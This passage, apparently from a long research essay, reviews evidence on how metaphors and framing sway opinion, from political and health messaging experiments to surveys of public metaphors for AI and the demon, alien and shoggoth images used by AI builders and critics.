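A third method, called trim and fill, estimates how many studies are missing by checking whether the results are lopsided around their average. It estimated that one study was missing, and adding it left the average at 0.11. The researchers also examined the p-values of the significant results. If people had adjusted their analyses until the p-values fell below 0.05, many would lie just under that threshold. Most were far lower, which suggests that at least some of the effects are real. This check uses only significant results, so it cannot show how many null results went unpublished.

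Experiments published in journals had an average d of 0.13, while those in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter averaged 0.05, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Chance could produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. Doctoral students usually have to report their experiments whatever the outcome, so the lower figure may well be closer to the truth. Brugman and colleagues accept that the real effects could be smaller than their estimates. The estimate for word-level frames is only 0.04, so even a modest downward correction would bring it close to zero.

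### Earlier meta-analyses and the range of results

The two other meta-analyses covered topics beyond politics. They report the correlation r between the type of message a person received and how much it persuaded them. With two equal groups and small effects, d is about twice r. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) found r = 0.07, or a d of about 0.14. Van Stee (2018) found r = 0.09, or a d of about 0.18, in studies from 2001 to 2015. If half of a control group agreed with a message, effects of these sizes would mean that 56% and 57% agreed in the group that received the metaphor.

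Both are above the word-level average for politics. Brugman and colleagues suggest this may be because political language is already full of metaphors, so one more may not give readers a new way of thinking. Format may also matter, since it was the strongest predictor of differences between the studies in Van Stee's analysis. No newer meta-analysis of metaphorical wording seems to have replaced these three. The closest is *When the Medium Is the Message*, which covers advertisements on unusual physical objects. These advertisements persuade better when the object is a good metaphor for the message, but that is little evidence about the wording of news reports.

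Sopory and Dillard also reported a much larger effect, an r of 0.42 (d of about 0.93), when a message used a single new metaphor for a familiar subject, introduced it early and did not extend it. They called these conditions optimal. An effect of that size would raise agreement from 50% to 82%. The benefit of introducing the metaphor early is consistent with the crime experiment in which moving the metaphor to the last sentence removed its effect, but the benefit of not extending it is harder to reconcile with Thibodeau's later finding that extended metaphors persuade better.

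A more general reason to distrust the 0.42 is that anyone who divides a set of studies by several characteristics and picks the most favourable combination will tend to find a large effect, partly by luck. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 1,149 studies covering 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. They found that specifying one or two favourable conditions barely increased the effects. Even with the best condition for each choice, the typical gain in r was only 0.06.

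Their reanalysis includes the 91 experiments on political metaphors and answers a question that the average leaves open, namely what the next experiment is likely to find. The confidence interval doesn't give this, because it describes only the uncertainty about the average. O'Keefe and Hoeken therefore calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study should fall 95% of the time. For metaphor it runs from r = −0.119 to 0.254, or a d of about −0.24 to 0.53. (Their average, r = 0.070, is slightly higher than a d of 0.11 implies, presumably because they converted and combined the results differently.)

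In the earlier terms, a new metaphor could plausibly lower support from 50% to 41% or raise it to 70%. The prediction interval is this wide partly because it covers both word-level and concept-level frames. Still, a writer who picks a metaphor because metaphors persuade on average can't be sure it won't backfire. The same is true of nearly every choice O'Keefe and Hoeken examined, since 28 of the 30 prediction intervals included effects in both directions. One of the two exceptions was the amount of evidence in a message, which had an average effect (r = 0.225) about three times that of metaphor.

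*The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021) reports a British experiment that also compared metaphor with 13 other rhetorical techniques. The researchers wrote 336 short arguments for and against 12 policies, including a sugar tax and a third runway at Heathrow. Each argument used one technique. They showed 3,317 people pairs of arguments about the same policy and asked which was more persuasive. Metaphors and personal attacks did worst on average, while appeals to expert authority were among the strongest.

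People can misjudge what is persuasive, but a separate experiment found that these ratings predicted which arguments changed other people's attitudes. Blumenau and Lauderdale compared metaphors with evidence and expertise, so their result does not mean that metaphors weaken an argument. The meta-analyses instead compare a metaphor with a literal version of the same message.

Researchers often respond to such mixed results by asking who is susceptible and when. Laenen's *Framing social policy preferences* reviewed more than 160 survey experiments and found strong support for the idea that framing effects depend on the frame, the audience, the speaker and the context, but identifying the specific conditions is harder. In *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024) reanalysed ten studies that had reported different effects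 on supporters of different parties. Many of the differences were not robust after they controlled for other characteristics that might explain them. For instance, a frame that seems to work only on Democrats might instead work on younger people, who are more often Democrats. Republicans' apparent immunity to the crime metaphors may likewise reflect some characteristic other than party.

### When people hear competing frames

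In most framing experiments, each person reads one version of a message and no rebuttal. Brugman and colleagues analyzed only the first frame that participants saw. But in ordinary politics, someone may read in one newspaper that AI is an animal slipping its leash and in another that it is only a power tool.

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022) pooled 138 experiments on political framing, most of it not metaphorical. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic experiments, where people encountered competing frames.

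The medium-sized effects of political frames don't justify raising the estimates for metaphor, because many of these frames work partly by giving people a new consideration, such as the cost of a policy or its consequences for free speech. The result for competition is more relevant to metaphor. If frames that supply reasons lose much of their force when someone offers an alternative, a metaphor that changes only the wording has little effect to lose. Flusberg and colleagues add that people can also reframe an issue for themselves, without an opponent to supply the alternative.

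### Why text analysts report stronger effects

Many of the boldest claims about metaphor come from studies that relate speeches and news coverage to political events. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (Boeynaems, Burgers and colleagues, 2017) compared 45 such studies with 64 that measured people's responses, mostly in experiments. The text analyses reported an effect in the expected direction for every metaphorical frame. Of the 64 response studies, 15 found no direct effect, and others had inconsistent results. For example, one experiment that described charges for faster internet traffic as "tollbooths" found no direct effect on opinion, but a second experiment with the same metaphor found one.

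Boeynaems and colleagues trace part of this difference to method. Text analysts start with an outcome that has already occurred and connect it to the language that surrounded it. One analysis in their review concluded that the phrase "war on terror" had created pervasive fear and restricted freedom. But the attacks of September 2001 would have frightened people under any name, and no one can observe how the following years would have gone with a different phrase. Text analysts also tend to choose metaphors that caught on, since politicians drop the ones that fail and analysts seldom study those.

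The rest of the difference may come from the metaphors themselves. Text analysts study real and often extreme cases, such as propaganda that calls a group parasites. Eleven of their 67 frames combined metaphor with exaggeration, compared with two of the 139 in the response studies. Experimenters may have found small effects because they chose mild metaphors for subjects that few people care about, such as job applications, tree-planting campaigns and crime in an invented city.

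Another difference is that people heard "war on terror" for years, while a participant in an experiment typically reads one text and answers questions straight away. Experiments with non-metaphorical frames have found that the effect of a single exposure fades but can last two or three weeks. The response studies in the review did not establish how long the effect of a metaphor lasts. A small d after one reading therefore does not rule out a larger effect from years of repetition, and the text analyses cannot measure that effect because they have no comparison group. Boeynaems and colleagues recommend that experimenters test the kinds of metaphor that text analysts study, and that text analysts examine the metaphors that failed.

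## How could a metaphor change a judgement?

Metaphors have small effects on average, but the effects vary widely, and knowing how metaphors work would help to predict where they matter. Suppose someone reads that a bank's AI is an animal that sometimes slips its leash, and then wants stricter rules for banks. Flusberg and colleagues describe several mechanisms that could produce such a change, and four of them are the main candidates for metaphor:

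- The metaphor may organise the reader's picture of the event. Someone who thinks of the AI as a dog will see a restraint that failed and want a stronger one.
- The word "animal" may prime related ideas, such as cages and bites, so that they come to mind more easily when the reader answers a question.
- An animal on the loose is alarming, and the reader may transfer that feeling to the AI.
- The reader may infer that the journalist, who presumably knows more about the case, believes that the AI is dangerous.

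Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, or different ones can operate in different readers. All four lead to the same answer on a survey, so to tell them apart, researchers need situations in which the mechanisms would produce different results.

### What each mechanism predicts

If a metaphor organises the reader's picture of a subject, its effect should depend on how the parts of the source fit together. Flusberg and colleagues cite a 2020 tweet in which *The Economist* said most Americans viewed the Postal Service favourably "despite billions in losses". One user replied that a service costs money rather than losing it, and that nobody says the military loses $750 billion a year. The deficit is a failure if we think of the Postal Service as a business, but an ordinary expense if we think of it as a public service.

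Such a metaphor should also work best at the start of a text, where it can affect how people interpret the rest. This fits the crime experiment in which moving "beast" or "virus" to the last sentence removed the effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky note that phrases in the crime report such as "defense systems" may mean different things in an animal attack and an epidemic. But Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor whether or not the text included such phrases, so their role remains uncertain.

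If a metaphor works by priming, its words should affect people's judgement even when nobody applies them to the topic. People who have just read "table" recognise "chair" faster, and researchers can use this speed-up to check whether a message has primed an idea. In one study that Flusberg and colleagues describe, students read about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally, presented as either a free-speech issue or a threat to public order. The free-speech version made them more tolerant of the rally but no faster at recognising words such as "liberty". Their tolerance depended instead on how important they considered free speech and public order.

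If metaphors change judgements through how unpleasant they feel, two equally unpleasant ones should have the same effect, whatever remedies they suggest. In their 2015 reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that "beast" and "virus" made crime seem almost equally severe, so severity can't explain why readers of the two words would prefer different policies. Emotion still might, because a severity rating would miss a difference between anger at a beast and fear of a virus. In a Dutch experiment on a news report about foreign investment, enthusiasm and anger helped to explain the report's effect on opinion, while contentment and fear did not.

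A metaphor could change a judgement because readers infer something about the writer from the choice of words. Telling readers that the metaphor was chosen at random would test this, because the inference should then disappear. Researchers have run a similar test on word order. People form a better impression of someone when a list of that person's traits begins with a good one, and they still did so after researchers told them that a computer had ordered the list at random.

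A metaphor may also put readers off the speaker. In another experiment, a message about "a plague of immigrants swarming into the country" made people more favourable to immigration. Alarm alone should have made them less favourable. A low opinion of the speaker would explain the result better, although the evidence on how metaphors affect people's opinion of a speaker is mixed.

### Is the word alone enough?

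In a 2011 experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested priming directly by asking participants for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" before they read a crime report that contained neither word. All but one participant gave a synonym, most often "animal" or "disease", so they had clearly thought about what the word meant. Afterwards, 64% of the "beast" group and 65% of the "virus" group proposed enforcement.

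Priming is therefore unlikely to explain all of the 17-point gap that appeared when the same words described crime, but it could explain part of it. Each group supplied only 100 to 120 usable answers, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 points in the opposite direction to 12 points in the predicted one. The test could have missed a priming effect of about 11 points, the size of the gap in the 2013 experiments.

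The synonym task also came before the report, so any primed ideas had time to fade. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reply that "beast" and "virus" had no effect in the report's last sentence, right before the question, where priming should have been strongest. Their argument assumes that the words do have an effect at the start of the report, which the later crime experiments leave in doubt.

Thibodeau, Crow and Flusberg (2017), in *The metaphor police*, found a similar pattern with another topic. People who read that police officers are guardians thought better of law enforcement than people who read that they are warriors, but the same words had no effect when they did not describe the police. Lewandowsky, in *Metaphors of policing*, reports the researchers' conclusion that the metaphors convey more than an emotional tone. The comparison rules out a general good mood from reading the word "guardian",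 but feeling could still play a part, because calling the police guardians also compliments them.

In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025), the philosopher Joshua Knobe argues that researchers should stop treating priming and framing as related. Classic framing effects have held up, but many famous priming results have not, such as the claim that sitting at a dirty desk changes people's moral judgements. It is well established that people recognise the word "chair" faster after "table", but there is doubt over whether such a small change in what comes to mind ever alters an opinion about policy.

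### Do readers know what influenced them?

Thibodeau and Boroditsky describe the influence of metaphor as covert. In 2011 they asked participants which part of the crime report had influenced them most. In the first experiment 3% of the students picked the metaphor, as did 7%, 15% and 10% of participants in the three later experiments that used one. Most people who read the first report picked the crime statistics. The first three of these four experiments found that the metaphor had an effect, and leaving out the participants who had picked it did not change those results. The last experiment found no effect.

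These answers reveal less than they seem to. The gap between beast and virus readers in the first experiment was 18 points, so the choice of metaphor may have changed the answers of as few as 18% of the students. The other 82% would then have been right to say that something else influenced them more. But only 3% named the metaphor, so if the effect was real, most of the students whose answers changed did not name it.

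Thibodeau and Boroditsky themselves raised another problem, that people might cite statistics to seem rational. In two of the 2013 experiments, they instead tested memory by asking participants to fill in the blank in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". The metaphor had as much effect on people who could not remember the word as on those who could.

But some participants may have consciously drawn a conclusion from the metaphor and then forgotten the word. When they were asked to recall it, they had already ranked the policies and could no longer see the report. The two experiments, with 524 participants between them, were also too small for a precise comparison of those who remembered the word with those who forgot it. Even if exactly half had forgotten it, the difference between the metaphor's effects on the two groups would have a margin of error of about 16 points, which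 is larger than the whole effect.

Studies of other frames conflict on whether framing sways people who are aware of its influence or people who are not. In one, a news report about an alleged sexual assault called either the accuser or the accused a victim. The label swayed only readers who cited it as an influence. In another, people read that Christians are "just as likely as Muslims" to commit terrorist acts. This wording treats Muslims as the standard of comparison, and it made people rate Muslims as more likely terrorists, but only if they did not cite the statement as important.

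An influence that people don't notice can still be easy to resist. Flusberg and colleagues report that framing effects often shrink or disappear when people have to explain their reasoning before they decide.

### Cancer as a battle

Health campaigns urge people to "fight" cancer to get them to act. In *The War on Prevention II*, Hauser and Schwarz (2019) tested whether this language also leads people to conclusions that campaigners don't intend. In four experiments, participants, most of whom were not patients, read about someone with cancer in either battle language or other terms.

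Battles are hard, and people who read a battle metaphor expected the treatment to be harder than other readers did. Their average difficulty rating on a seven-point scale was higher in all four experiments, by 0.09 to 0.36 points, although only two of the differences were statistically significant. The combined effect was d = 0.23. But in the first two experiments, the battle version also used the word "malignant" for the tumour and the plain version did not, so readers may have responded partly to that medical detail.

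The third experiment also measured fatalism by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "people who are meant to get cancer will get it whatever they do". On a five-point scale, average agreement was 2.53 among people who had read about a battle and 2.24 among those who had read about a journey (d ≈ 0.33). Hauser and Schwarz explain the difference by arguing that surrender is one way to respond to an attacker.

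A campaigner who says "fight" does not mean that prevention is hopeless, so readers who simply adopted such a speaker's view should have become less fatalistic. The battle group was instead more fatalistic than the journey group. This result fits the idea that the metaphor organised readers' thinking better than the idea that readers inferred what the speaker believed. However, the text was a story about a patient, not a campaign message. The evidence is also weak, because 19% of the battle group and 11% of the journey group dropped out before the fatalism questions. The experiment had no neutral control either, so the difference may have arisen because the journey metaphor made readers less fatalistic.

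Hauser and Schwarz also expected the battle metaphor to make people more vigilant. Soldiers watch for the enemy, so people who think of cancer as an enemy would see a doctor promptly about a suspicious symptom. In the fourth experiment, 33% of those who read the battle metaphor and 30% of those who read the journey metaphor gave answers that marked them as likely to delay, a difference easily explained by chance.

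One weakness of the idea that metaphors organise thought is that it can explain opposite results. A battle suggests fighting back at least as readily as surrender, so the theory could have explained a fall in fatalism as well as a rise. For a good test, researchers need to establish beforehand which features of the metaphor's source people will transfer. Thibodeau and Boroditsky did this by asking people how a city should deal with a literal beast or virus.

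Hauser and Schwarz's earlier paper, *The war on prevention* (2014), comes closer to separating the effect of a metaphor's structure from the effect of the feeling it evokes. Describing cancer as an enemy reduced people's intentions to limit risky behaviour and did not increase their intentions to seek monitoring or treatment. Hauser told Cancer Today that changing five words in a paragraph was enough to produce the effect, although he also called the studies small. In USC's *Cancer as a journey, not a battle*, Schwarz explains that "soft" lifestyle changes do not seem like a way to fight a war. Self-restraint became more appealing when the researchers presented it as a way of fighting the enemy. Gloom is a poor explanation for that, since this wording was more hostile.

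### Is it a mistake to follow a metaphor?

Many researchers have treated framing effects as evidence of irrationality, because people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. In the standard example, officials expect a disease to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the programme's outcome is described as "400 people will die", they tend to prefer the gamble.

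Flusberg and colleagues agree with critics such as the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez and the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie that it can be rational to respond to wording. Speakers usually choose their words for a reason, so listeners can learn something from the choice. For example, a listener may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will. One researcher found that adding "exactly" eliminated the effect of the wording, but other experiments conflict with this finding.

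A metaphor can provide information in the same way. Suppose that well-informed writers call crime a virus 60% of the time when poverty is its main cause and 40% of the time when it is not. If a reader initially thinks the two situations equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{poverty} \mid \text{"virus"}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.6$$

The reader should therefore become somewhat more favourable to social reform. In the crime experiments, participants saw a randomly assigned word, so the word contained no information about Addison. But they did not know this, and could reasonably have trusted the writer.

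This defence does not apply to readers who transfer a feature that the target lacks. Soldiers can surrender, but that is no reason to think people can't reduce their risk of cancer. Thibodeau and Boroditsky quote a similar complaint from the economist Paul Krugman about a plan to "jump-start" the American economy. A stalled car may need only one jolt, but Krugman thought the economy needed sustained support.

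Knobe instead suggests that people may have three stable intuitions about the disease problem that contradict one another: the safe option is right under one description, the gamble is right under the other, and the description should not matter. If something similar is true of metaphors, comparing two of them could help people notice the conflict. This would fit Bermúdez's argument that looking at an issue through different frames can improve reasoning.

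### What if the reader already knows the subject?

The mechanisms predict different things for a well-informed reader:

| How the metaphor works | Expected effect on someone who knows the subject |
|---|---|
| Organises the reader's picture | Weaker, because the reader already has a detailed picture |
| Primes related ideas | Much the same, because the ideas come to mind anyway |
| Carries a feeling | Much the same, unless the reader also has a settled attitude |
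| Reveals the speaker's view | None, unless the speaker seems to know something the reader does not |

Some of the best evidence comes from a basketball study that didn't use metaphors. People who knew little about the NBA, the American professional league, valued a player more when told he made 60% of his free throws than when told he missed 40%. Fans showed no such difference. They knew that the average player does much better, so they could judge whether 60% was good without relying on the wording.

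Expertise does not always protect people from the effects of framing. Physicians choose differently between treatments depending on whether the figures refer to survival or death, perhaps because it is hard to apply medical knowledge to numbers without context. Studies of political news have even found larger framing effects on better-informed people, provided that they did not already hold strong opinions. These people may find it easier to connect the message with what they know. Detailed knowledge of a subject can therefore weaken a metaphor's effect by leaving it less to organise, or strengthen it by giving the reader more to connect it to.

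Knowledge of the subject a metaphor draws on matters too. In one experiment, students listened to strong or weak arguments for a compulsory thesis. When the message included a sports metaphor, the strength of the arguments made a difference only to students who liked sports.

Readers may also know a metaphor too well for it to change their judgement. Hauser and Schwarz argue that a metaphor has no visible effect if people already think in its terms, if it seems inapt, or if its implications don't seem to apply to the problem. But they also report that "fight" and "battle" are among the ten verbs that most often appear shortly before "cancer" in a large collection of American English. By their own reasoning, another battle metaphor should have made little difference to their participants. Unless researchers measure familiarity and aptness in advance, they can use these conditions to explain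 away almost any null result.

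## What metaphors do members of the public use for AI, and how have these shifted?

A metaphor may have little effect on people who already know it, so it matters which metaphors people use for AI on their own. The largest study of this is *From Tools to Thieves* (2025). Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 12,933 Americans for a metaphor for AI. Many answered in the form "AI is like ___ because ___".

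The researchers dropped 30 people who gave an invalid age or finished the survey implausibly fast. Because some participants might have let a chatbot answer for them, the researchers also put versions of the question to ChatGPT 100 times and discarded any answer that closely resembled one of its replies. This left 11,790 metaphors. A program grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers revised the groups by hand until they had 20 clusters.

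### Calculators, brains and fairy godmothers

These are 12 of the 20 clusters:

| AI is like a... | Share of answers | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | "A hammer that can either be used to build or destroy things" |
| Brain | 10% | "AI is like an electronic brain" |
| Search engine | 9% | "AI is like a search engine because that's all it actually is" |
| Assistant | 8% | "it can complete tasks that you direct it to" |
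| Robot | 8% | "a robot that tries to think" |
| Computer | 7% | "AI is computers making answers for you" |
| Child | 4% | "it is still very young however it will grow older" |
| Mirror | 4% | "It feels like a distorted mirror" |
| Teacher | 3% | "AI is like a professor because it always has the answer" |
| Friend | 2% | "a friend you never had, but maybe never wanted" |
| God | 1% | "AI is like a God because It knows everything" |
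| Thief | 0.5% | "AI is a grave robber" |

No single metaphor dominates. Even "tool", "search engine" and "computer" together make up only about a quarter of the answers. Some answers are barely metaphors, since a person who calls AI a computer may mean it literally.

The metaphors that commentators argue about most are rare. None of the 20 clusters is for aliens or monsters, and the few parrots are in the animal cluster (2%), which also includes many dogs. People expressed fear through other metaphors. One compared AI to a tame wolf, and another to the golem of Jewish folklore, which "will inevitably turn on its creator". A cluster's name is a poor guide to the attitudes in it. The god cluster, for example, includes someone who thought AI knew everything and someone who considered it the biggest threat to our existence besides nuclear weapons.

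### Scoring human-likeness, warmth and competence

To track attitudes over time, Cheng and colleagues gave each answer three scores. The score for human-likeness relies on the fact that English speakers call people "he" or "she" and things "it". A program replaces "AI" in the sentence with a blank, and a language model estimates how likely each pronoun is to fill it:

$$A = \log\left(\frac{\text{probability of a human pronoun}}{\text{probability of a non-human pronoun}}\right)$$

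For the sentence "AI always has the right answer", the model might give "he", "she" and similar words a combined probability of 45%, and "it" a probability of 15%. The ratio is 3, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. For "AI is a calculator", the probabilities could be 2% and 60%, which gives a score of about −3.4. Any score above zero counts as human-like, and the researchers report the percentage of answers that meet this threshold.

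Psychologists use warmth and competence to study how people judge one another. To score answers on both, the researchers started from 6,180 words that earlier work had linked to high or low warmth or competence. A language model converted each word into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that words with similar meanings had similar vectors. The researchers then subtracted the average vector of the cold words from that of the warm words to get a direction from cold to warm. An answer's warmth score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and that direction, and it ranges from −1 to 1. They scored competence the same way.

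These scores are crude for single answers. The program rated "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm, but rated a comparison with a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave as cold and incompetent. Averages over a thousand answers can still show a change if the program makes similar mistakes every month. They are weaker evidence for another of the study's findings, that every cluster except the thief was warm on average, because that depends on where zero lies on the scale, which in turn depends on the word lists.

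### Did Americans come to see AI as more human?

Over the study, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer compared it to a computer or a search engine.

The percentage changes in warmth and competence are hard to interpret because zero on these scales doesn't mean an absence of warmth or competence. For example, a rise of 0.02 would be 40% if average warmth started at 0.05, while a fall of the same size would be 8% if average competence started at 0.25. The percentages therefore don't show that warmth changed five times as much as competence.

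The evidence for the trends is the correlation between monthly averages and time, which was 0.80 for human-likeness, 0.62 for warmth and −0.60 for competence. With only twelve monthly averages, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.58, in either direction, one time in 20. Warmth and competence barely pass this threshold. Human-likeness is well above it, with a p-value of about 0.002, and it still rose when the researchers used the average pronoun score instead of the share above zero (r = 0.69). These calculations treat the months as independent, so they understate the uncertainty if a popular new chatbot or a change in recruitment affected several months in a row.

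There were also 20 trends in individual metaphors to test, so about one should have passed the 5% threshold by luck. Eleven did, so luck could explain some of them but not all. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here requires a p-value below 0.0025, or a correlation of about 0.78. Only two trends are that strong, the declines of the computer (−0.92) and the synthesizer (−0.91), a cluster for things that combine existing material into something new. The teacher and the friend, at about 0.75, narrowly miss the stricter threshold, and the assistant, at about 0.6, misses it by more.

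These changes are not independent of each other. The shares add up to 100%, so when fewer people say "computer", the combined share of other answers must rise. Some clusters are also very small. The friend cluster contains 286 answers, or about 24 a month, and chance would often move a monthly count that small up or down by five.

*Metaphors for AI*, a research overview on the blog Making Science Public (2025), describes the study as tracking metaphors longitudinally and concludes that people are humanising AI more. But the researchers surveyed different people each month, so they did not observe anyone changing their mind. The share of white participants also fell, from 74% in May 2023 to between 56% and 64% in each of the first four months of 2024, and non-white participants gave more human-like metaphors.

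The change in participants' racial mix could explain only a small part of the rise in human-like metaphors. The white share of participants fell by about 13 percentage points on average. Even if non-white participants had been 20 points more likely to give a human-like metaphor, this change would have added less than 3 points to the overall share of such metaphors. If that share started at 30%, a 34% increase would have added about 10 points.

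A change in what people mean by "AI" is harder to rule out. Someone who thought of AI as software in 2023 and used a chatbot marketed as an assistant a year later may reasonably have switched from "computer" to "assistant". They would have switched because they had a different product in mind, and they might think a given machine no more human than before.

It is also uncertain how well the results describe Americans in general. About two thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and no more than 3% were listed as 65 or over in any month. Cheng and colleagues call their sample nationally representative and took weighting benchmarks from national surveys, but giving the few older participants more weight doesn't make them typical of older Americans.

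### Metaphors and trust

After giving their metaphor, participants rated their trust in AI on a five-point scale, by saying how far they agreed that it would be accurate, safe and good for most people. They also rated their willingness to adopt it, which included relying on its decisions and sharing their feelings with it. The researchers then tested how well they could predict these ratings, adding information in three steps:

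| Information used | Variation explained: trust | Variation explained: willingness to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, date and use of AI | 12% | 10% |
| Adding the 20 clusters | 15% | 13% |
| Adding human-likeness, warmth and competence | 21% | 18% |

Demographics and use alone explain 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and scores raises this to 21%. Cheng and colleagues correctly describe this as a 75% increase, but about four fifths of the variation remains unexplained. The metaphor a person chose adds only about 3 percentage points, while the three scores, which draw on the whole answer, add about twice as much.

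People who compared AI to a thief trusted it 0.6 points less than otherwise similar people. This was the strongest link with trust of any cluster, although the estimate comes from only 57 answers. Those who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it slightly more, by about 0.15 points.

The study can't show that metaphors change trust or adoption, since people who already distrust AI may call it a thief for that reason. Making Science Public nevertheless takes the results as evidence that both can be "metaphorically manipulated". Many of the answers also state an opinion outright. One participant compared AI to "a trusted professor because it always has the right answer", and we would expect such a person to agree that AI is accurate. To that extent, the warmth and competence scores are one expression of an opinion being used to predict another.

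Cheng and colleagues asked every participant for a metaphor before asking them to rate their trust, so some people may have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just written. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and say their data don't support conclusions about cause and effect.

Differences between groups are also evidence against a simple link between human-like metaphors and trust. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men did, yet they trusted AI less. Their metaphors also portrayed AI as less warm and less competent, and in the full model warmth and competence predicted trust much better than human-likeness did. Non-white participants' metaphors scored higher than white participants' on human-likeness, warmth and competence, and non-white participants trusted AI more. They were also more likely to call AI a genie or a god.

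### Studies since August 2024

Researchers do not seem to have asked a comparable group of Americans the same question since, so it is unclear whether these trends continued. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports the closest survey, which asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, compared with 8% for robots and science fiction and 3% for search engines.

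These answers are examples of AI or things people associate with it, so they can't be compared directly with metaphors. Pew had not asked the question before, so there is no earlier figure. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the spread of chatbots changed what people describe when asked about AI.

"Friend" made up 2% of the metaphors in 2023 and 2024. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 31% of AI companion users in a May 2026 Elon University survey said they considered their chatbot a friend. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey offered people the word "friend" and the 31% covers only people who use AI for companionship.

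The written explanations are more informative than the percentage. One person told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that AI is like a friend because it understands them, advises them and helps with job applications. Another trusted AI "because he's completely aware of who I am". For people like these, "friend" may be a literal description. Others were less sentimental and valued AI because it is always available.

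*Frictionless Love* (2026) looks for such roles in Reddit posts about AI companions. It uses a language model, rather than a survey, to complete the template "AI is like ___ because ___" for each post. If a user writes that a companion "gently mirrors" emotions, the model may fill in "a mirror", although the user never made that comparison. The resulting roles are interpretations of what people wrote, and a different model might produce different ones.

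The question most similar to the American one was asked in Türkiye. In November and December 2025, 332 students aged 14 to 18 in the city of Artvin completed the sentence "Generative artificial intelligence is like … because …" (Özbay, 2026, *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*). The table shows their answers beside the American ones.

| Image | US adults, 2023–24 | Turkish students, late 2025 |
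|---|---|---|
| Book, encyclopedia or library | 5% | 18% |
| Brain (in Türkiye, also a human or wise person) | 10% | 18% |
| Teacher or guide | 3% | 12% |
| Assistant | 8% | 12% |
| Tool, computer or search engine | 26% | 8% |
| Friend (in Türkiye, also a parent or psychologist) | 2% | 7% |

The students chose human roles much more often and machines much less often. This may not be a continuation of the American trend, because the two groups differ in almost everything else. Teenagers answering a researcher's question in a classroom are likely to think of homework, which would favour teachers and encyclopedias. The Turkish question was also about generative AI, while the American one was about AI as a whole. Özbay recruited volunteers from only four schools, and the ten published categories add up to 312 answers, which leaves 20 students unaccounted for.

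About 5% of the students' answers concerned risk and responsible use, including comparisons to medicine, a weapon and a cheat sheet. Making Science Public describes one study in which Vietnamese teachers called generative AI a "double-edged sword", a "magic key" and a "diligent assistant", and another in which Chinese learners of English compared it to people, tools, brains, food and medicine. In *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025), a small interview study, eight professors treated AI as a discussion partner, often calling it a "buddy" or a "sparring partner". These studies are too small or specialised to show how common any metaphor is in a country, but they show that Americans are not the only ones who compare AI to people.

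Metaphors for AI may also vary by language. Renzi and Napolitano (2026) found that English metaphors were mostly practical, such as "tool", "assistant" and "productivity engine", while Italian ones drew more on philosophy, mythology and culture. However, their material came from the media, blogs and forums, where people may choose more striking images than they would in conversation.

The same caution applies to the one account of a more recent shift. In August 2024, the blog Making Science Public used the chatbot Claude to sort the metaphors then in use, such as the crystal ball, the oracle and the digital assistant. By November 2025, the blog described metaphors as having become more critical and more specific. Despite the apparent conflict, both this account and the growing warmth that Cheng and colleagues measured could be right, because the blog covers a later period and the language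 of people who write about AI. The blog also did not count how often anyone used each metaphor.

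## What do images of AI as a monster, an alien or a child claim?

Few members of the public compare AI to a monster or an alien, but some of the best-known people who build it or warn about it do. Each of their images makes a claim about what AI is like. That claim can be true or false whatever the image does to an audience, which is a matter for experiments, such as those that describe AI as a Pandora's box. The images map onto AI development as follows:

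| Image | Developers are like | What goes wrong | What the image suggests doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demon | A summoner with a pentagram | The demon breaks out | Never summon it |
| Creature in the dark | A frightened child | The child pretends the creature is a pile of clothes | Keep the light on and tame the creature |
| Tiger cub | The owner of a charming pet | The cub grows up | Give it away, unless you can be sure of it |
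| Alien mind | People who bring an alien to Earth | Its aims conflict with ours | Stop until we understand it |
| Shoggoth | Masters who put a mask on a slave | The mask slips | Look behind the mask |
| Child | Parents | The child learns bad lessons | Raise it well and trust it more as it matures |

The people who use these images often ask for something milder than the last column.

### Demons, creatures and tiger cubs

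In October 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. In a longer quotation from CSER, a research centre on existential risk, Musk refers to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but turns out to be wrong.

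Musk's image of summoning a demon is therefore mainly about overconfidence. He asked for "some regulatory oversight", perhaps at the national and international level. Regulation would not help if AI really were a demon, and the only sensible policy would be not to build it.

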